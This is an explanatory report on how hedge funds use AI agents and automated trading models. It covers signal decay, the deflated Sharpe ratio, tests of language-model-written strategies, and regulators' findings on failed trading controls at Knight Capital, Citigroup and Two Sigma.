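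In Man Group's discretionary investing, agents gather information and people choose the investments. Tushara Fernando, the firm's head of data and AI, described a portfolio manager looking for bottlenecks in the AI industry. An agent transcribed a podcast in which an engineer at a large computing company said that big enough data centres were becoming hard to find. The manager could infer that demand for networking between data centres might rise, and decide whether to invest on that basis. The agent influenced the decision by selecting what the manager read.

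Citadel sets a similar limit on AI in its fundamental teams, which pick investments by studying companies. In October 2026, Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance* summarized a Business Insider report from a Bloomberg conference where executives described their use of agents. Some Citadel teams have built AI versions of themselves that do research independently. The firm encourages its fundamental investors to use AI to challenge their ideas and prepare for meetings, but not to have it form an investment thesis on its own. It also restricts agents to designated computing environments.

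At the same conference, Greg Bond, Man Group's chief investment officer, warned of "cognitive surrender", in which employees rely too heavily on AI output. This is a problem for any firm that leaves the final decision to people. A manager who always adopts the thesis her AI double researched is in the same position as the trader who approves every order.

Neither Man Group nor Citadel described agents that send their own orders. Bridgewater comes closest to doing so. Basak reported that the AIA fund would include models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity, and the risk notice on the AIA Labs page says that the firm may use AI tools "directly for investment and asset allocation decisions" once it has judged the use and oversight consistent with its obligations. The notice would cover anything from a language model that reads the news and supplies one input to a forecast to an agent that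 plans a trade and carries it out. Jensen said in 2024 that language models hallucinate and don't know what greed and fear are. Aaron Linksy, a founding member of the AIA team, said at the October 2026 conference that the firm had not yet worked out how to keep autonomous agents from exposing it to security or operational risks.

A fund doesn't need a language model to trade with very little human involvement. XAI Asset Management (a different company from Elon Musk's xAI) runs a systematic fund that updates itself and trades with minimal human intervention, according to *How This AI Hedge Fund Updates Itself*, an interview for the newsletter AI Street. Its Bayesian method starts with estimates of how markets are related and revises them as new data arrive. At such a fund, the system makes many of the small changes to the model that Renaissance's staff would discuss at a meeting.

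McCombs School of Business warns that dozens of funds may build signals on the same two or three language models, feed them the same news and end up with the same positions. If more funds give language models a large part in trading, reviewing each fund separately will miss this danger, because a reviewer at one fund sees only its own portfolio, which could look sensible even if forty competitors hold a very similar one.

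### How common is full autonomy?

In a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published in November 2024, financial firms in Britain reported that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous.

The survey covered banks and insurers as well as investment firms, so its results apply only roughly to hedge funds. It also counted each AI use equally, regardless of importance. A firm with 49 document-search tools and one model that trades its entire portfolio without approval would report that 2% of its AI uses were fully autonomous.

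Most of the funds in this section say that people approve the models and the models choose the trades. The table gives each firm's own account or a news organisation's report.

| Fund | What the model decides | What people decide | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citadel | Some signals for quantitative and discretionary strategies | Investment theses in fundamental teams; where agents may operate | Senate Homeland Security Committee, 2024; Hedgeweek, 2026 |
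| WorldQuant | In some cases, which combination of alphas to use | Whether a strategy may trade | Senate Homeland Security Committee, 2024 |
| Numerai | A suggested list of shares, from contestants' predictions | Whether to deploy a system | Senate Homeland Security Committee, 2024 |
| Bridgewater, Pure Alpha | How to apply people's rules across markets; some research | The rules, with human intuition carrying more weight than AI | Bridgewater, 2026; Gestión, 2026 |
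| Bridgewater, AIA | The rules and most investment decisions | How to train the system; help with risk, data and execution | Basak, 2024; Bridgewater, on its position entering 2026 |
| Man Group, models built by agents | Which ideas to test and how to code them; trades after approval | Whether a model may trade clients' money | The Transcript Desk, 2026 |

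## Who creates new strategies when models make the trades?

A fund whose models choose the trades still needs new models, because the old ones gradually stop working. Finding replacements takes a lot of people. WorldQuant had more than 1,000 employees in January 2024, according to staff of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, and managed a little over $7 billion.

### How quickly signals fade

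The best evidence on how trading signals fade comes from those that academics have published. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 measures that earlier studies had used to predict which shares would do better than others. Average returns were 26% lower after the original study's data ended and 58% lower after publication. At those rates, a signal that earned 10% a year in the original study would have earned 7.4% after the data ended and 4.2% after publication.

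McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as an upper limit on the effect of data mining, which means searching past data until a pattern turns up. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who read the research and traded on it. Consistent with this, returns were higher for signals concentrated in shares that are risky or hard to trade, where patterns are harder for competitors to exploit.

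Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, compared published signals with ones found by brute force. They searched 29,000 accounting ratios and kept those with a t-statistic above 2, a common threshold for ruling out chance. In both groups, about half of the predictive power remained after the original sample period. Published signals that were explained as a reward for taking risk, or derived from an economic model, did worse than the rest. A good theory therefore seems to give less assurance than one might hope that a signal will keep working.

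Newer signals also fade more, as measured by the loss in their Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by volatility. (A fund that beats the risk-free rate by 8% a year with volatility of 10% has a ratio of 0.8.) *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, a paper on the website of the fund manager CFM, reports that this loss is five percentage points greater for each later year of publication. If signals published in one year lost 30% of their Sharpe ratio, those published four years later would lose about 50%.

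A fund that keeps its signals secret avoids the effect of publication, but rivals can find the same patterns in the same data. If a fund has 100 equally useful signals and each loses a tenth of its strength every year, it needs about ten new ones a year to maintain their combined strength.

### From idea to live model

All six firms in the Senate inquiry described a similar process of research, then peer review and testing, then launch. The toolmaker signal from the first section, for example, is used to buy shares that have fallen further than their industry without any news. A researcher might think the recovery will be stronger when few shares changed hands during the fall, because one impatient seller could have caused the drop. She would write down this idea and the result she expects before looking at any returns.

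Next she cleans the data. Renaissance told the Senate staff that it takes in around ten terabytes a day and keeps them for future simulations. For this signal, the main danger is missing companies. If the data supplier has deleted firms that went bankrupt, the data will omit fallen shares that never recovered, and buying fallen shares will look safer than it was. She also has to date each company report by the day it came out, or the backtest will use news that nobody had yet.

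She then runs the backtest on the earlier years and leaves the most recent ones untouched. If the idea passes, a colleague reviews it. Ideally, the reviewer reruns the test in different software, since *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) warns that one strategy can have materially different Sharpe ratios depending on the program that simulates it.

What a reviewer looks for depends on how the firm organises its models. Renaissance's researchers propose models that change or add to its three trading systems, so a reviewer there presumably checks whether the whole system trades better with the change. A bad change to a shared system could affect thousands of trades on its first day, whereas a mediocre model in WorldQuant's library of approved models could sit unused for years without costing anyone money.

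After approval, a cautious firm starts with a small amount of money, as Bridgewater did when it tested its AIA strategy with $100 million. Such a trial is a poor test of whether the strategy makes money. The t-statistic of a Sharpe ratio is roughly the ratio multiplied by the square root of the number of years (Gencay, 2026, *What survives honest evaluation?*). For a strategy with a true ratio of 0.6, the expected t-statistic is only 0.4 after six months and takes about eleven years to reach 2.

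A short trial can expose faulty code and measure the cost of trading, which has to be assumed in a backtest. *Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) describes an automated research system that rejected two candidate strategies because they lost money at double the assumed cost. Nobody had measured the actual cost, so the rejections may have been mistakes.

If the trial goes well, the firm gives the model its full allocation and watches for decay. Man Group compares live results with the original research and tracks how fast it expects each signal to fade, as its portfolio manager Ziang Fang explained in AI Street's *Inside Man Group’s AlphaGPT*. Deciding when to retire a strategy is still hard, because one bad year is weak evidence that its signal has stopped working. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 earns less than the risk-free rate in about one year in six.

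### How luck produces a good backtest

Suppose a research team tests 1,000 worthless strategies, each with a true Sharpe ratio of zero, on five years of data. The measured ratios will still vary because five years is a small sample. Their standard error, the typical distance between a measured ratio and the true one, is about $1/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.447.

About 13 of the 1,000 strategies will have a measured ratio above 1. The highest of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard errors above the mean, so the best strategy will have a measured ratio of about $3.24\times0.447\approx1.45$. Its expected future profit is zero before costs and negative after them.

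If the team had tested only that strategy, 1.45 would be impressive, since a worthless strategy does that well about once in 1,700 attempts. A reviewer therefore has to know how many other strategies the team tried, which she can't tell from the winning backtest.

Bailey and López de Prado proposed a correction in 2014, the deflated Sharpe ratio, which Gencay sets out in two steps. The first calculates how high the best ratio would be by luck alone. If $N$ is the number of strategies tried and $V$ is the variance of their Sharpe ratios, the threshold is

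$$S_0=\bigl(0.423\,z_{N}+0.577\,z_{eN}\bigr)\sqrt{V}.$$

Here $z_M$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normal draw exceeds once in $M$ attempts on average, and $e$ is about 2.718. In the example, $V$ is 0.2 and $N$ is 1,000, so $S_0$ is about 1.46, almost exactly what the best worthless strategy achieved.

The second step estimates how confident one can be that the strategy's true ratio $S$ is above the threshold, given $T$ observations of its returns:

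$$\text{DSR}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{(\hat S-S_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1-g\hat S+\frac{k-1}{4}\hat S^{2}}}\right).$$

$\Phi$ converts a number of standard deviations on the normal curve into a probability, and $\hat S$ is the measured ratio. For daily data, $\hat S$ and the threshold must both be daily figures, about a sixteenth of the annual ones. The skewness $g$ is negative for a strategy with occasional large losses, and the kurtosis $k$ is high when extreme returns are common. Either one makes the denominator larger, which lowers the probability for a strategy that beats the threshold.

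If returns follow a bell curve, the winner in the example scores about 0.5, no better than a coin toss. To reach the usual standard of 0.95, it would have needed an annual ratio of about 2.2. A team that tested only one strategy, chosen in advance, would have needed a ratio of only 0.74.

The correction depends on researchers counting every attempt, including those they abandoned after a quick look. Counting also takes judgement, because a thousand small variations on one idea are not a thousand independent attempts. The formula does not protect against contaminated data either. Gencay planted a strategy whose inputs included the next day's return, and it had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 and a perfect deflated score of 1.00. Someone still has to check where the data came from.

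### When language models propose the strategies

Man Group's systematic equity unit calls its team of strategy-writing agents AlphaGPT. According to the newsletter AI Street, the agent that evaluates each idea checks whether the result is statistically significant, carries acceptable risk and makes economic sense. The firm told AI Street that the system can produce a viable research idea in minutes rather than days.

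Fang said that AlphaGPT has to state its hypothesis first and may not reverse a signal after seeing the results. A researcher who can turn a losing "buy" signal into a "sell" signal has in effect tested two strategies while reporting one. Developers also read the code line by line before it is used, and the investment committee applies the same thresholds as for human research.

These rules are sensible, but requiring an economic rationale may help less than it seems to. Chen and colleagues found that theory-backed signals faded more than others, even when human researchers and journal referees had vetted the theory. A language model can write a plausible rationale for almost any pattern. Fixing the test in advance gives stronger protection.

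Man Group's claims about output are hard to interpret. In July 2025 Fang said the committee had approved several dozen AlphaGPT signals for live trading, according to Hedgeweek's *Man Group deploys agentic AI for quant signal discovery*. That is more than the 15 or 20 models Gary Collier counted a year later. They may have counted different things, since one model can combine several signals. Fang also said that when AlphaGPT repeated research on data the firm had already studied, it produced ideas staff had not considered. He gave no figures for the signals' earnings.

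The number of attempts matters more when a system can make them quickly. *Chain-of-Alpha* (2025) describes a system that can keep proposing signals indefinitely. With five years of data, the best Sharpe ratio expected from luck alone is about 1.13 after 100 worthless attempts and 1.73 after 10,000. Because this threshold rises fairly slowly, a much wider search could be worthwhile if it found a very strong strategy. But a wider search makes modest strategies harder to identify. A strategy with a true ratio of 0.8 would pass the test if a researcher had proposed it alone, but nobody could distinguish it from noise among 10,000 candidates.

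Another problem is that a language model asked to invent a rule for trading in 2020 may draw on articles in its training text about which shares did well that year. *Profit Mirage* (2025) investigates this kind of leakage in trading agents. A McCombs School of Business commentary on the paper reports that even the best agents lost at least half their performance when tested on periods after their training data ended.

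Several researchers have therefore tested AI-written strategies on data that the search never used. Gencay had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compose 100 strategies from a fixed list of components, then repeated the experiment with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. For comparison, he put his own human-written trading system for gold through the same procedure. Zhang's system also restricts the language model, which only fills in a form, while ordinary code runs the tests and uses the final stretch of data only once.

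| Strategy | Sharpe ratio in the research data | Sharpe ratio in later data |
|---|---|---|
| Best of GPT-4.1's proposals (Gencay) | 1.69 | 0.18 |
| Best of Claude Sonnet 5's proposals (Gencay) | 0.44 | −0.33 |
| Language model's rule for trading options (Zhang) | 2.94, then 3.34 in a second check | 0.26 |
| Human-written system for gold (Gencay) | 0.33 | −0.12 |

GPT-4.1's best strategy gained 4.7% over the four later years, while simply holding the shares returned 40.8%. The strategy had already fallen short on the deflated Sharpe ratio, scoring 0.86 against the required 0.95. The weakness of Zhang's options rule was harder to detect. The rule traded only on Mondays and Tuesdays and passed every early test. Any firm that accepted a Sharpe ratio above 3 as proof would have put it into use.

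People write bad strategies too. The gold system, for example, lost 13% over nine years in which gold gained 257%. None of these experiments compares AI with a team of professional researchers who have a large fund's data, so they can't show which is better at finding signals.

A strategy that fails a strict test may still have value. In five shorter runs, GPT-4.1 kept arriving at the same type of strategy, and all five winners made money in the later data, with Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70, but four years was too short to confirm an edge of that size. Zhang's roughly two dozen campaigns produced two findings that passed their tests, including one on how shares recover after a market-wide crash. He presents them as research results, not strategies ready for trading.

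*Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models newer than GPT-4.1, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 3,042 Chinese shares. Each model could try up to five strategies on data from 2022 and 2023 before committing to one for 2024. Run at different levels of reasoning effort, the nine models produced 38 strategies. Thirteen made money in 2024, and one beat the 17.1% return of an equal-weighted market, by 1.4 percentage points. (The abstract says that no model beat the market, which is true only of each model's highest-scoring run.) The comparison was a little harsh on the models because trading costs were deducted from their returns but not from the market's. But the models are recent enough that their training text probably covered 2024, which could have helped them.

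*Quant-Arena* also compared the models' single attempts with strategies they revised in response to results. Revising raised every model's overall score, but it raised the 2024 return of only four of the nine. The average score improved by 10.4 points on the research years, 2022 and 2023, and by 5.7 on the sealed year, 2024, so part of what the models learned was specific to the research years. GPT-6 Astra's best run did comparatively well mainly because it held cash on three-quarters of trading days and avoided a crash early in 2024. Einsia AI, the company behind the benchmark, ranks its own strategy far above all nine models. Because that strategy is proprietary, outsiders can't tell whether its developers had already studied the 2024 data.

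A margin of 1.4 points could easily be luck. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) tested agents that pick shares directly. Two runs of the same model with different random seeds ended 5.2 points apart on average. The agents favoured companies with good news, but earned just as much without the headlines. They were much better at following instructions. Adding one rule about holding cash reduced the share of a GPT-based agent's portfolio held in stocks by 30.3 points, and the reduction appeared in all six pairs of runs. Wang concludes that the people who build such agents should supply the profitable idea themselves.

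The clearest measured gain so far is in producing strategies that are ready to test. When Gencay's program checked each component as the model added it, 99 of GPT-4.1's 100 proposals were valid. In an earlier set-up without those checks, all 60 proposals failed because they contained invented features or settings. Getting valid proposals from a model saves researchers a good deal of coding, but they still have to do an important part of the invention, because a model that can only combine approved components will not find a strategy that needs a new one. In Zhang's system, people have to extend the code before the program can test anything outside its vocabulary.

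### Innovation outside finance

Economists have also studied whether AI and analytics help firms in other industries innovate. Babina and co-authors (2024) examine AI investment and product innovation, and Wu, Hitt and Lou (2020) examine which kinds of innovation data analytics supports.

Both studies measure the use of AI or analytics, not the removal of managers. A company can invest heavily in AI and still have a manager approve every decision, so even a strong link between AI and new products would not show that firms innovate more when managers are less involved.

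## How can people stop a trading algorithm, and when have the controls failed?

A model that has passed every test can still do a lot of damage if a technician installs it badly or an employee changes it without permission. Trading firms and exchanges therefore place a series of controls between the model and the market. Regulators have described in detail how such controls failed at two firms. Knight Capital, an American broker, lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of unintended trading in August 2012, and Citigroup's London trading arm sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake in May 2022. In a third case, the systematic fund manager Two Sigma left a known weakness in its models unfixed for more than four years.

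Knight and Citigroup's trading arm are not hedge funds. But hedge funds usually reach an exchange through a broker, so their orders have to pass both their own controls and the broker's.

| Control | Who sets it | What triggers it | How fast it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of changes | The firm's research and technology managers | A proposed change to a model or its code | Hours to weeks, before the new version trades |
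| Pre-trade limits | The firm or its broker | An order above a set size, price or exposure | A fraction of a second |
| Warnings | The firm | An order above a lower threshold | Instant, but someone has to read them |
| Live monitoring | The firm's trading and risk staff | Unusual orders, prices or positions | Seconds for an alert, often minutes for a response |
| Kill switch | The firm | A person's command or an automatic threshold | Almost instant after the command |
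| Price bands and trading halts | The exchange, under regulators' rules | A sharp price move | Usually seconds |

The main US rule is Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010. It covers brokers and dealers with direct access to an exchange, including those that let customers place their own trades through the broker's connection. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), these firms need controls reasonably designed to stop erroneous orders and orders that would push a customer or the firm itself over a preset credit or capital limit. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

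The EU's equivalent is a set of technical standards called RTS 6. A firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately, which the standards call kill functionality. It must also generate real-time alerts within five seconds of the event and assess its own compliance every year. Britain kept RTS 6 in domestic law after leaving the EU, according to Charles Russell Speechlys' *FCA Multi-Firm Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls*. Neither the American rule nor RTS 6 requires a person to approve each order.

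### Changes to models and code

Managers decide who may edit a model, who must check the edit and how staff install the new version. This is the slowest control, but the delay is acceptable because the new version is not trading yet.

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. Most had formal procedures for releasing algorithms and did so gradually, and some began with small pilot trades that staff watched closely. Some firms required a senior manager to approve every change, and some looked for important changes that staff had wrongly classed as minor. At the weaker firms, policies were out of date or nobody had written down what counted as a material change.

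Requiring approval for model changes does little good if employees can make changes without it. In January 2025, the SEC announced charges against Two Sigma. It said employees had recognised by March 2019 that weaknesses in certain models could hurt clients' returns, but the firm did not address the weaknesses until August 2023. The SEC also said the firm failed to supervise an employee who made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, which affected its investment decisions. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts involved and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, which also settled a separate charge of violating the SEC's whistleblower protection rule.

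Two Sigma fired the employee in 2024, and in September 2025 prosecutors charged him with money laundering and two kinds of fraud. Each of the three counts carries a sentence of up to 20 years in prison. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, the indictment alleges that after Two Sigma discovered his unauthorised changes, he made more to hide them. The charges have not been proven in court.

The later controls are poorly suited to catching this kind of tampering, because a slightly altered forecasting model can keep sending orders of normal size at normal prices, which stay within every limit. A firm could run a nightly program that compares each model in use with its last approved version, but that only helps if the person editing the model cannot also edit the approved version.

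Knight's failure began with a mistake involving its order router, SMARS, which split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders, as the program in the first section split 200,000 toolmaker shares into 400 pieces. An old function on the router, Power Peg, used to count the shares traded and stop when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

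In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to let its customers take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. The code reused the on-off setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. No second technician checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

When the programme opened on 1 August, the setting activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. The eighth server kept sending child orders long after it had filled the parent orders. Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders, at about 1,500 trades a second. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have identified the missed server and prevented the event.

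Firms must also decide how to handle a fault in a model that is already trading. In 2011 the SEC brought its first cases over errors in quantitative models, against the fund manager AXA Rosenberg and its co-founder Barr Rosenberg. It accused the firm of concealing a programming error. Rosenberg accepted a permanent ban from the industry and a $2.5 million fine, without admitting or denying the allegations. Pittman (2017), in *Quantitative Investment Models, Errors, and the Federal Securities Laws*, argues that correcting a model is an investment decision, much like revising a research report, and that the law should not hold quantitative managers to a stricter standard than other managers.

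Pittman had been a lawyer for AXA Rosenberg, but his argument is reasonable for flawed forecasts, which every manager makes. It is much less convincing for a weakness like Two Sigma's, because deciding who can edit a model requires no judgement about markets.

### Pre-trade limits

Many of the firms in the FCA's review ran their pre-trade checks on an internal server, so that an order over the limit could not leave the firm. The FCA found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten firms, though at some it was unclear who was responsible for them. But limits are not enough if they apply to the wrong quantity.

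On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge part of a client's trade. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index, instead of the box for their value. At nearly $7,700 a unit, the basket of shares to be sold came to $444 billion.

The order system had hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, at $2 billion and at 200 million shares for each company in the basket. Of the 349 orders, they stopped 58, worth $248 billion. But no hard block applied to the basket as a whole, so a cap of $2 billion on each of the 349 companies could let through almost $700 billion. Citigroup's New York desk had limited the size of whole baskets since 2013, and by 2022 the limit was $4 billion. The FCA found that such a limit in London would have cancelled the entire order.

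Citigroup introduced the $4 billion limit in London eleven days after the error, and cut the limit for each company to $250 million. But $4 billion is still 69 times what the trader meant to sell, and a tenfold error, at $580 million, could pass both limits. A hard limit has to leave room for the largest legitimate trade, so it is less likely to catch errors that fall within the range of normal trades.

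Knight also had limits, but it had not connected them to anything that could stop an order. The unwanted shares accumulated in an internal account with a $2 million limit on its gross position, which is the value of the shares owned plus the value of those sold short. In 45 minutes Knight acquired $3.5 billion of shares in some companies and went short $3.15 billion in others, an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, the account would have reached its limit in less than a second, and a router linked to that limit could have stopped the orders then.

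Another Knight control limited the price of each order to within 9.5% of the best price available in the market. It did not apply to orders that customers sent before the market opened to take part in the opening auction, and all 212 orders in question were of that type.

### Warnings to staff

A soft block depends on a person to read a warning and decide what to do. Citigroup's system showed 711 warnings about the basket in one pop-up window, 18 at a time. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees the soundness of large British financial firms, lists 65 of them as hard blocks and the rest as soft. Reading them all would have meant going through 40 screens, but the trader could dismiss all the soft warnings with one click, and did so without scrolling down.

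Missing market data had also spoiled two of the most useful figures. Any basket worth more than $100 million triggered a warning that should have shown its total value, but the warning for this one contained only a notice that the value could not be found. The trader also checked a field that multiplies the number of units by the index's price. The system used minus one in place of the missing price, so the field showed minus 58 million, the number the trader expected to see. The system would have been safer if it had refused any order whose value it could not calculate.

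The FCA rightly criticised the design of the pop-up, but bad design does not fully explain why the trader then clicked "OK" on a final confirmation window. That window showed the value of the remaining basket as about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times what the trader had intended. A trader who sees a similar window on every order may well stop reading the number.

From 8:01 on the morning of Knight's failure, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that referred to the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had almost an hour and a half to investigate before the market opened at 9:30. But it had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not usually look at them. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them afterwards to diagnose the problem.

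### Live monitoring

Once an order is trading, other staff may notice a problem that the trader has missed. Citigroup's trading system produced alerts fast enough for this, with 284 in about six seconds, one for each order above $25 million. But the team that usually watched for them was on leave and had handed over to a desk that mainly dealt with outside clients. When European share prices fell, that desk called colleagues and checked the news to find the cause, but did not at first connect the fall with an order from its own firm.

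A second team was monitoring for disorderly markets, but the Prudential Regulation Authority found that the team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later when nobody had replied.

Automatic controls on live orders did much better. Four of them suspended 242 of the orders, worth $163 billion, while the basket was trading. One of the four suspended trading in a share if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. It could have done more, but Citigroup had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020 because the pandemic had made prices volatile.

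Higher volatility explains the increase. If daily price changes follow a bell curve with a volatility of 1.5%, a 5% move is more than three standard deviations, and on average fewer than one share in a basket of 300 will move that far in a day. If volatility rises to 5%, about 95 of the 300 will, and staff will spend much of the day releasing legitimate orders. But Citigroup did not review the 15% threshold in the next two years. The FCA found that a 5% threshold would have suspended more orders on the day of the error and reduced the amount sold.

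Knight's monitoring relied entirely on people. Its main tool displayed positions after trades were made, produced no automatic alerts and did not show the limits, so the person watching had to remember them. Senior staff noticed a large position building up when the market opened, but they could not quickly tell where it was coming from, because the account held trades from several sources and the tool fell behind during heavy trading and gave inaccurate reports.

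### Kill switches

Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technology team tried to diagnose the problem while the router was still sending orders. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too and made the problem worse.

Knight's loss of $460 million over 45 minutes averages about $10 million a minute, so five minutes of hesitation cost about $50 million. At that rate, an automatic stop set to act after a loss of $2 million would have halted the router in about 12 seconds. A program tracking losses in real time might have needed longer, because the rate is an average and Knight realised its full loss only once it had disposed of the shares.

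Knight would have reached a $20 million loss limit in about two minutes, and could still have avoided most of the loss. A $2 million limit could be too strict for a firm that handled about a tenth of all American share trading, since an ordinary bad morning might trigger it. By the time of the SEC's order, the firm had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

The Citigroup trader who made the mistake was the first to recognise it. At 9:07 the trader opened a risk screen, expecting a long position of about $1.1 billion, and saw a short position of $800 million that was growing rapidly. Cancelling the order took several attempts and succeeded at 9:10:30. By then Citigroup had been selling for almost 14 minutes, at an average of about $100 million a minute, so the last three and a half minutes may have added about $350 million to the sales. The error cost the firm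 $48 million.

Stopping an algorithm partway through its trades can create a new risk. A fund might be buying $10 million of the toolmaker's shares and selling short $10 million of a competitor's, so that the effects of a fall in the whole industry would roughly cancel out. If someone presses the kill switch after the purchases but before the short sales, the fund is left with a $10 million bet on the industry. A kill switch also doesn't undo trades already made. When Knight finally stopped its router, it still had $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, and someone had to decide how to get rid of them.

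### Exchange price bands and trading halts

If a firm's own controls fail, the exchange may still interrupt trading. US regulators tightened the rules for these interruptions after the flash crash of 2010. Price bands prevent trades too far from a share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. If the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, the whole share market normally halts for 15 minutes.

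European exchanges have more freedom to choose their thresholds. In its revised standards, ESMA asks them to consider a share's volatility, how easily it trades and how many orders are waiting at nearby prices, according to PostTrade 360's *ESMA finalises MiFIR standards on volume cap, SIs and circuit breakers*.

These halts protect the market better than they protect the firm that made the mistake, because exchanges trigger them based on prices, and a firm can build a very large position without moving prices far. Citigroup's error coincided with a fall of just over 4% in a broad European index within five minutes, too small a fall to halt the American market.

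Knight's trades contributed to price moves of more than 5% in 75 of the 154 stocks, and 37 of those moved by more than 10%. The current US price bands, introduced the following year, might have paused trading in some of these stocks, but a pause in one stock would not have stopped Knight from trading the others.

Employees can also get around an exchange's limit while trying to help. The Prudential Regulation Authority describes an earlier incident at Citigroup, in May 2018, when a client wanted to move 3.5 million shares in one company from another bank. This required Citigroup to buy and sell the same number of shares at the day's closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its €20 million limit on a single order.

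Citigroup's staff saw that the exchange had rejected the purchase and resent it as two smaller orders. The first, for 2 million shares, reached the closing auction in time and had no price limit. The second was too late, and staff did not notice the rejected sale until the auction was over. The purchase pushed up the closing price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The exchange had correctly blocked the original purchase and sale, but the firm's monitoring screen did not show staff that the two belonged together.

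### Too little control, or control badly used?

Two Sigma had too little control over its own staff. The employee used access that the firm had failed to restrict, and the firm didn't fix this weakness for years after people there had recognised it. More human discretion over the models would have made the problem worse. The firm needed a rule that no one person could change a model alone.

At Knight, the main problem was also too little control. People were watching, but they had no automatic stop and no emergency instructions. They did have control over the code on the servers, but the changes they made to it increased the damage. It is hard to blame them much, since they were trying to understand in minutes a fault that originated in a change made seven years earlier.

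Citigroup is the clearest case of a person using a control badly, because the trader could have cancelled the whole basket but chose to override the warnings. Automatic controls stopped or suspended about $418 billion of the $444 billion basket, or 94%. Monitoring staff stopped none of it, and the trader cancelled almost all of the rest.

These cases probably make people look worse than they are, because regulators investigate disasters, not the bad orders that traders cancel after reading a warning. Still, the most helpful decisions would have been ones people could have made calmly in advance, such as setting a limit on the whole basket or asking a second technician to check eight servers. The trader's recovery is also consistent with this, because the risk screen showed one total to compare with an expected figure, which is much easier than judging 711 separate warnings.

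### Reviewing the controls

Firms are supposed to find such gaps in their regular reviews. Knight's reviews mostly checked which controls existed and whether they worked as intended, and nobody considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the market access rule, without noticing that the certification had to be that the controls themselves complied.

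Knight had an earlier accident in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly traded on data left over from a weekend test and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

Citigroup had been warned about its trading controls too. The Prudential Regulation Authority had criticised them repeatedly from 2018 onwards, and the firm's own auditors had found weaknesses. The firm had also tested its systems one at a time, without following a trade through all of them. Following one through might have shown that a basket could pass from one system to the next without meeting a limit on its total size.

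The Prudential Regulation Authority fined Citigroup £33.9 million in its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised it. The FCA imposed a separate fine of £27.8 million, and together the fines exceeded Citigroup's trading loss. Knight paid only $12 million, less than 3% of its trading loss, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The loss itself pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

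The FCA's 2025 review found that firms' self-assessments had improved since its previous review in 2018. Some firms still left out parts of RTS 6, such as the training of compliance staff. At others, compliance staff did not understand the algorithms well enough to challenge the people who ran them. Some firms' simulated tests covered too few market conditions. The FCA gave every firm individual feedback and asked two for attestations, or formal assurances, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

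The review drew on firms' own assessments and supporting documents, a data request, and meetings, so it is better evidence that procedures exist than that they would work in an emergency. Knight's reviewers had also found that the firm's controls worked as intended.

The 2025 review created no new requirements. In February 2026, ESMA (2026) published its briefing on algorithmic trading, which gives national regulators more detailed expectations on pre-trade controls, governance, testing and outsourcing, because their practices had differed in these areas. The briefing is not binding, as CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* points out, but a firm that ignores it can expect questions from its supervisor.

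Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* says ESMA's briefing grew out of a review of pre-trade controls that followed a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets. That crash was almost certainly the one that coincided with Citigroup's error. More consistent supervision could help firms that operate in several countries, but it will not by itself make their internal controls consistent. Citigroup, for example, had the right limit in New York for nine years before it installed one in London.

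## Should managers override a model during heavy losses?

Kill switches and pre-trade limits protect a firm when its software does something nobody intended. They help less when a model works as designed and still loses a lot of money. The losses may be bad luck, in which case the manager should leave the model alone, or the patterns it trades on may have disappeared, in which case she should stop it before it loses more. The fund's monthly results can look the same in both cases.

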